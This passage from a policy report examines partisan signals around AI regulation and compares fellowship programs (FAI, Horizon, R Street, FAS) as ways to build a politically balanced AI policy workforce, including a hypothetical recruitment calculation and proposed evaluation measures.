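- **Names that change answers.** Pollsters could describe a testing law to some people and add that Democrats proposed it for others. A large drop among Republicans would resemble what the words "Common Core" did in Louisiana.
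- **Party-line votes on testing.** A split over state laws would reveal less, because each party already contains people on both sides of that question.
- **Punishment of dissenters.** Primary opponents might attack Republicans for supporting AI rules, as they attacked Bob Inglis and others over climate, or conservative groups might lower the ratings of members who vote for them.
- **Silence from former critics.** If Bannon, Hawley or the religious leaders stopped criticizing AI companies after White House pressure, Republican voters would lose the people who now tell them that a loyal conservative can want regulation.
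- **Fewer laws in Republican states.** Legislators in Texas and elsewhere would stop proposing AI rules that they had recently been proud of.

Democratic and Republican voters already differ in how seriously they take AI risk, but the other signs of a party split are mixed or absent. Republicans still criticize AI companies in public without obvious punishment, and some Republican-led states have passed AI laws. Keeping the issue bipartisan will be harder over the next two years, because a Democratic Congress can now send Trump AI bills. His first veto or signing of an AI safety bill would give Republican voters their strongest party cue yet on the issue.

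## Which of these methods could build a politically balanced AI policy workforce?

A fellowship that recruits from one party and pays people to work full-time in congressional offices could probably do the most to balance the AI policy workforce. ClearPath already does this for conservatives interested in energy. In AI, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a center-right technology think tank, offers conservatives a part-time course. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for full-time jobs but doesn't recruit by party.

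How far the field leans to one side is uncertain. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that most people in AI safety advocacy lean left and seem to ignore potential allies on the right, but this was his impression rather than a survey finding.

### Advocates, specialists and junior staff

A party needs trusted advocates who can tell its politicians that a position is safe to hold. It also needs technical specialists to work out what a law should require and what it would cost, and junior staff to read the research, brief legislators and track bills.

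Prison reform and biodefense mostly supplied advocates, such as Grover Norquist and Tom Ridge, and specialists, such as Tony Fabelo and Gerald Parker. ClearPath's fellowship mainly supplied junior staff.

Junior staff who know AI are scarce in both parties. Irwin (2026) found in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is* that apparently no House member employed a personal aide who worked only on AI. Aides covered it as one of several subjects. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced a bill to make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, was about to hire the first such aide.

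Most of the technical knowledge comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them. Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over in January 2027. They will then choose most of the committees' AI experts. Republicans will have fewer committee jobs to offer but will still need people in their own offices and in the Trump administration. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy in the US government* warns that many government roles in the field are partisan, so a person's options depend on which party holds power.

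### What current programs offer

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) describes its course on its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* page. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a shorter course in *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. For Horizon, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the placements and later careers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives the salaries, and its job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*, gives the number of fellows. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* helps people with technical or other expertise turn an idea into policy.

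| Program | Participants | Time | What they receive | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI | 20 conservative policy professionals in summer 2026 | Eight weeks, 2 to 4 hours a week | Talks, a mentor, a weekend retreat and a $1,500 stipend | Job titles of 38 fellows |
| R Street | House and Senate policy staff | Six Thursday evenings, 2 hours each | Talks and off-the-record discussion | None |
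| Horizon | 35 subject experts in 2026 | Ten weeks of part-time training, then a full-time job for up to two years | A salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000 | All fellows placed; more than 90 percent of alumni moved to full-time policy or government roles |
| Federation of American Scientists | Mostly early- and mid-career professionals new to policy | Five months, about 5 hours a week | Training, a mentor, editing and a $5,000 stipend | Policy memos |

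The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) runs a course that covers the basics of AI, national security, energy, competition with China, jobs, and AI's effects on children and families. Fellows write a two-page memo and need no technical background. The first class met for six weeks in summer 2025, according to an FAI invitation. The second and third classes, in 2026, had 20 fellows each and met for eight weeks.

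The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) calls its winter 2027 class the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, but it is almost certainly the same program. It has the same length, stipend and six topics, with "SI" in place of "AI", and FAI mentions "previous cohorts" although no earlier class had used the new name. FAI gives no reason for the change, but President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The new name also drops "conservative", though the course is still for "conservative policy professionals".

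FAI's list of 38 fellows from the first two classes includes 15 who work for members of Congress or congressional committees, three of them on the Senate Commerce Committee. Others work at the Heritage Foundation, the State Department and the software company Palantir. The list doesn't show who already had these jobs, and FAI designed the course for people who are already employed, so the 15 can't be counted as placements. One winter 2026 fellow, Emerson Alden, was listed as an FAI research intern and was an FAI research fellow a few months later, but an intern's promotion at the host organization is weak evidence of the course's effect.

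Horizon's results are better but still hard to interpret. Its placement rate is perfect partly because host offices don't have to pay the fellows' salaries. The share of alumni who moved to policy jobs is more informative, though applicants might have found such jobs without the fellowship. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" but gave no breakdown, so it is impossible to say how much the program helps with political balance.

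Several other programs choose people for their expertise. TechCongress lends technologists to Congress, and its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows placed in House and Senate offices in 2026. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists 28 people, including a Marine Corps pilot, a satellite engineer and a philosophy student. Some of them may well be conservatives, but their biographies don't mention party, so a Republican chief of staff who needs an aide can't tell which.

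### Which methods suit AI?

**Posts inside ideological think tanks** suit AI policy well. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) could give AI specialists the kind of position that the Texas Public Policy Foundation gave Marc Levin. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025) reports that its staff nearly tripled that year and calls FAI the center-right's "primary vehicle" for technology and industrial policy. FAI economist Sam Hammond has discussed AI on Steve Bannon's podcast.

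Such a post also comes with the institution's views. Dean Ball, the best-known writer on AI at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argued that the government should test advanced models under voluntary agreements rather than mandatory licensing. In 2026 FAI also launched a legal project to defend AI from "government overreach". The signers of the Humans First letter, by contrast, wanted mandatory rules. A donor who funds conservatives to work on AI risk should expect some of them to oppose strict rules, and may need to fund posts at more than one institution to represent both conservative positions.

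Keeping people will also be harder than it was in prison reform. Ball is leaving for a senior job at OpenAI, though he will remain a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. No industry as wealthy as AI was trying to hire Levin.

**Free technical help to legislators** has already started. FAI's Daniel King helped with a bill to stop companies from training their models on the outputs of American models without permission, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it unanimously. FAI doesn't say what King changed, and a bill to protect American technology was unlikely to divide the parties anyway.

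The Federation of American Scientists publishes more detailed proposals. Under one memo in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), federally funded research centers would test AI models against classified standards for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would still decide which models count as dangerous enough for early government review. The memo's estimate for the first year's cost is roughly $30 million to $75 million.

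Pew's analysts could base their forecasts on years of prison records, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A specialist can estimate what a testing law would cost but not how many disasters it would prevent. So if legislators don't already want a law, free analysis is even less likely to persuade them than it was in prison reform.

**Paired leaders** are harder to find for AI than for biodefense, because few former cabinet members have spent years on AI policy. Institutions can pair up instead. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI)'s *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026), FAI, Horizon and the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, run a network of almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. Its members meet senior AI policy figures at private dinners and have visited AI developers in San Francisco.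 FAI and Horizon also held a three-day workshop in August 2026 for people considering careers in AI policy, which the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised to students.

These partnerships can introduce people who would otherwise meet only as opponents. They are less balanced than the biodefense commission, though, because none of the three organizations is openly progressive.

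**Advisers who rotate into government** can keep expertise available to a party while it is out of power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q3 2023* (2023) reports that Alexei Bulazel had already worked for the National Security Council when FAI made him a senior adviser. He later returned to the council as senior director for cyber. Like Parker at the biodefense commission, he had his credentials before he joined, so FAI can't take credit for them. An AI program could do the same at low cost by offering part-time posts to officials when an administration ends, but this would preserve the supply of experts without increasing it.

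**One-party fellowships** best fit the shortage of junior staff. FAI has shown it can fill a class of conservatives twice a year, but its participants stay in the jobs they had. Horizon pays its fellows a salary, which FAI's course does not, and already places fellows at FAI. In a joint program, FAI could choose the fellows, Horizon's method could be used to pay and match them, and the congressional office could make the final decision, as it does with ClearPath. FAI appears interested in something like this. MATS's *FAI AI Team*, a page from a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists "conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement" among the topics that FAI's mentors would supervise.

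Democratic offices would need their own program, because a Democrat who knows about AI and jobs doesn't necessarily know about severe risks. Their need is more urgent in one respect, since they are about to fill most of the committee posts.

### A hypothetical field of 100 people

Suppose that 100 people work on AI policy and 15 of them are conservatives. These numbers are invented, and so is the target of 40 percent. If the field adds only conservatives and nobody leaves, the number to add, x, has to satisfy:

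(15 + x) ÷ (100 + x) = 0.40

A field of 100 people with 15 conservatives would need 42 more for conservatives to make up about 40 percent, or 57 out of 142. If half of all fellows stay in AI policy, a program would have to train 84 conservatives to add 42. That would require five classes of 20, which would take about two and a half years at two classes a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

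| Assumption | Conservatives to add | Fellows to train | Classes of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of fellows stay | 42 | 84 | 5 |
| A quarter stay | 42 | 168 | 9 |
| Nine in ten stay | 42 | 47 | 3 |
| Half stay, but the field first doubles with the same political mix | 84 | 168 | 9 |
| Half stay, and they replace 25 people who are not conservatives | 25 | 50 | 3 |

If the field doubles without changing how it usually hires, the program has to train twice as many people. It needs to train far fewer if conservatives fill ordinary vacancies. Employers in a growing field could therefore do as much for political balance through their normal hiring as a special program could.

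Paying 84 people a $1,500 stipend for an eight-week course would cost $126,000, while paying them for a year at Horizon's lowest salary would cost about $6.6 million. But a participant in the course counts toward the 42 only if it leads them to take up AI policy when they weren't already working on it. A Senate aide who covers telecommunications might do that, while a Heritage analyst who already writes about AI would learn something without changing the workforce's political balance.

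### Tokenism, expertise and partisanship

Recruiting by party becomes tokenism when an organization wants conservatives' names but not their judgment. The evangelical climate campaign came close to this with its 86 signatures. *Making a conservative case for alignment* advised advocates to build relationships around shared values before seeking policy commitments. A fellowship can follow that advice by letting conservatives choose the fellows and not testing applicants' views on AI risk. FAI asks applicants for evidence of judgment and for a willingness to engage with competing perspectives. If some fellows later argue against the rules a donor wants, that would at least suggest the program recruited independent thinkers.

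The worry about expertise is partly justified. FAI's weekly sessions and reading total 16 to 32 hours, and R Street's total 12. That is enough time to teach an aide what to ask, but not how to judge a safety test. This level of training is acceptable for most junior jobs, as it is for ClearPath's fellows.

Whether standards fall also depends on how many people apply. More than 3,700 applied to the Federation of American Scientists' program, which has no political requirement. If only one in 20 were conservative, that would still be 185 people, or about nine for each place in a class of 20. Even if many were unsuitable, a program with that many applicants wouldn't have to accept weak ones. For specialist jobs such as evaluating models, it makes more sense to ignore party, because both sides need well-designed tests.

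Recruiting by party could also make AI more partisan. Congressional offices already hire by party, and a conservative fellowship could deepen that division if each side learns about AI only from its own experts. Even the terms people use for AI now signal party. Giella reports that Trump has said anyone who doesn't use the term "super intelligence" is "the enemy". FAI's new name may reassure a Republican office and put off a Democratic one.

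Mixed classes are one remedy. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, promises "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship" within a single group in its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. The libertarian Cato Institute includes Democrats in its congressional fellowship, and one of them said their perspective had changed because of Cato's speakers. But a mixed program still has to attract people who may distrust its host. It would probably work better to recruit through institutions that each side trusts and then bring the fellows together for part of the training, as FAI and Horizon's network does with people further along in their careers.

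### Measuring more than placements

A count of placements mostly shows that offices will accept free help. Programs could learn more from these measures:

- **Retention.** After two and five years, how many fellows still work on AI policy, and how many have employers who pay them from their own budgets?
- **Knowledge.** Fellows could take the same test before and after training. Nearly all of Cato's participants said in surveys that they understood policy and their peers better, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as Cohen's students showed.
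- **Quality of work.** Experts from both parties could grade memos without knowing who wrote them.
- **Trust across parties.** Staff on the other side could say whether they had asked a fellow for advice or worked with one on a bill.
- **Independence.** A program could record how often its fellows publicly disagree with its donors. If they never do, critics will have a reason to call them the donors' lobbyists.

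Each measure needs a comparison group, because ambitious people who apply for fellowships often do well without them. The fairest method would be to choose fellows by lottery from equally qualified finalists, then follow both the winners and the losers. Where a lottery isn't practical, the program could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

A study comparing fellows with finalists who lost the lottery would need fairly large groups. If 50 percent of the fellows and 30 percent of the finalists still worked on AI policy after two years, by a standard calculation the study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A program with classes of 20 would need five classes to enroll enough fellows, so several programs could get an answer sooner if they used the same measures and pooled their results.
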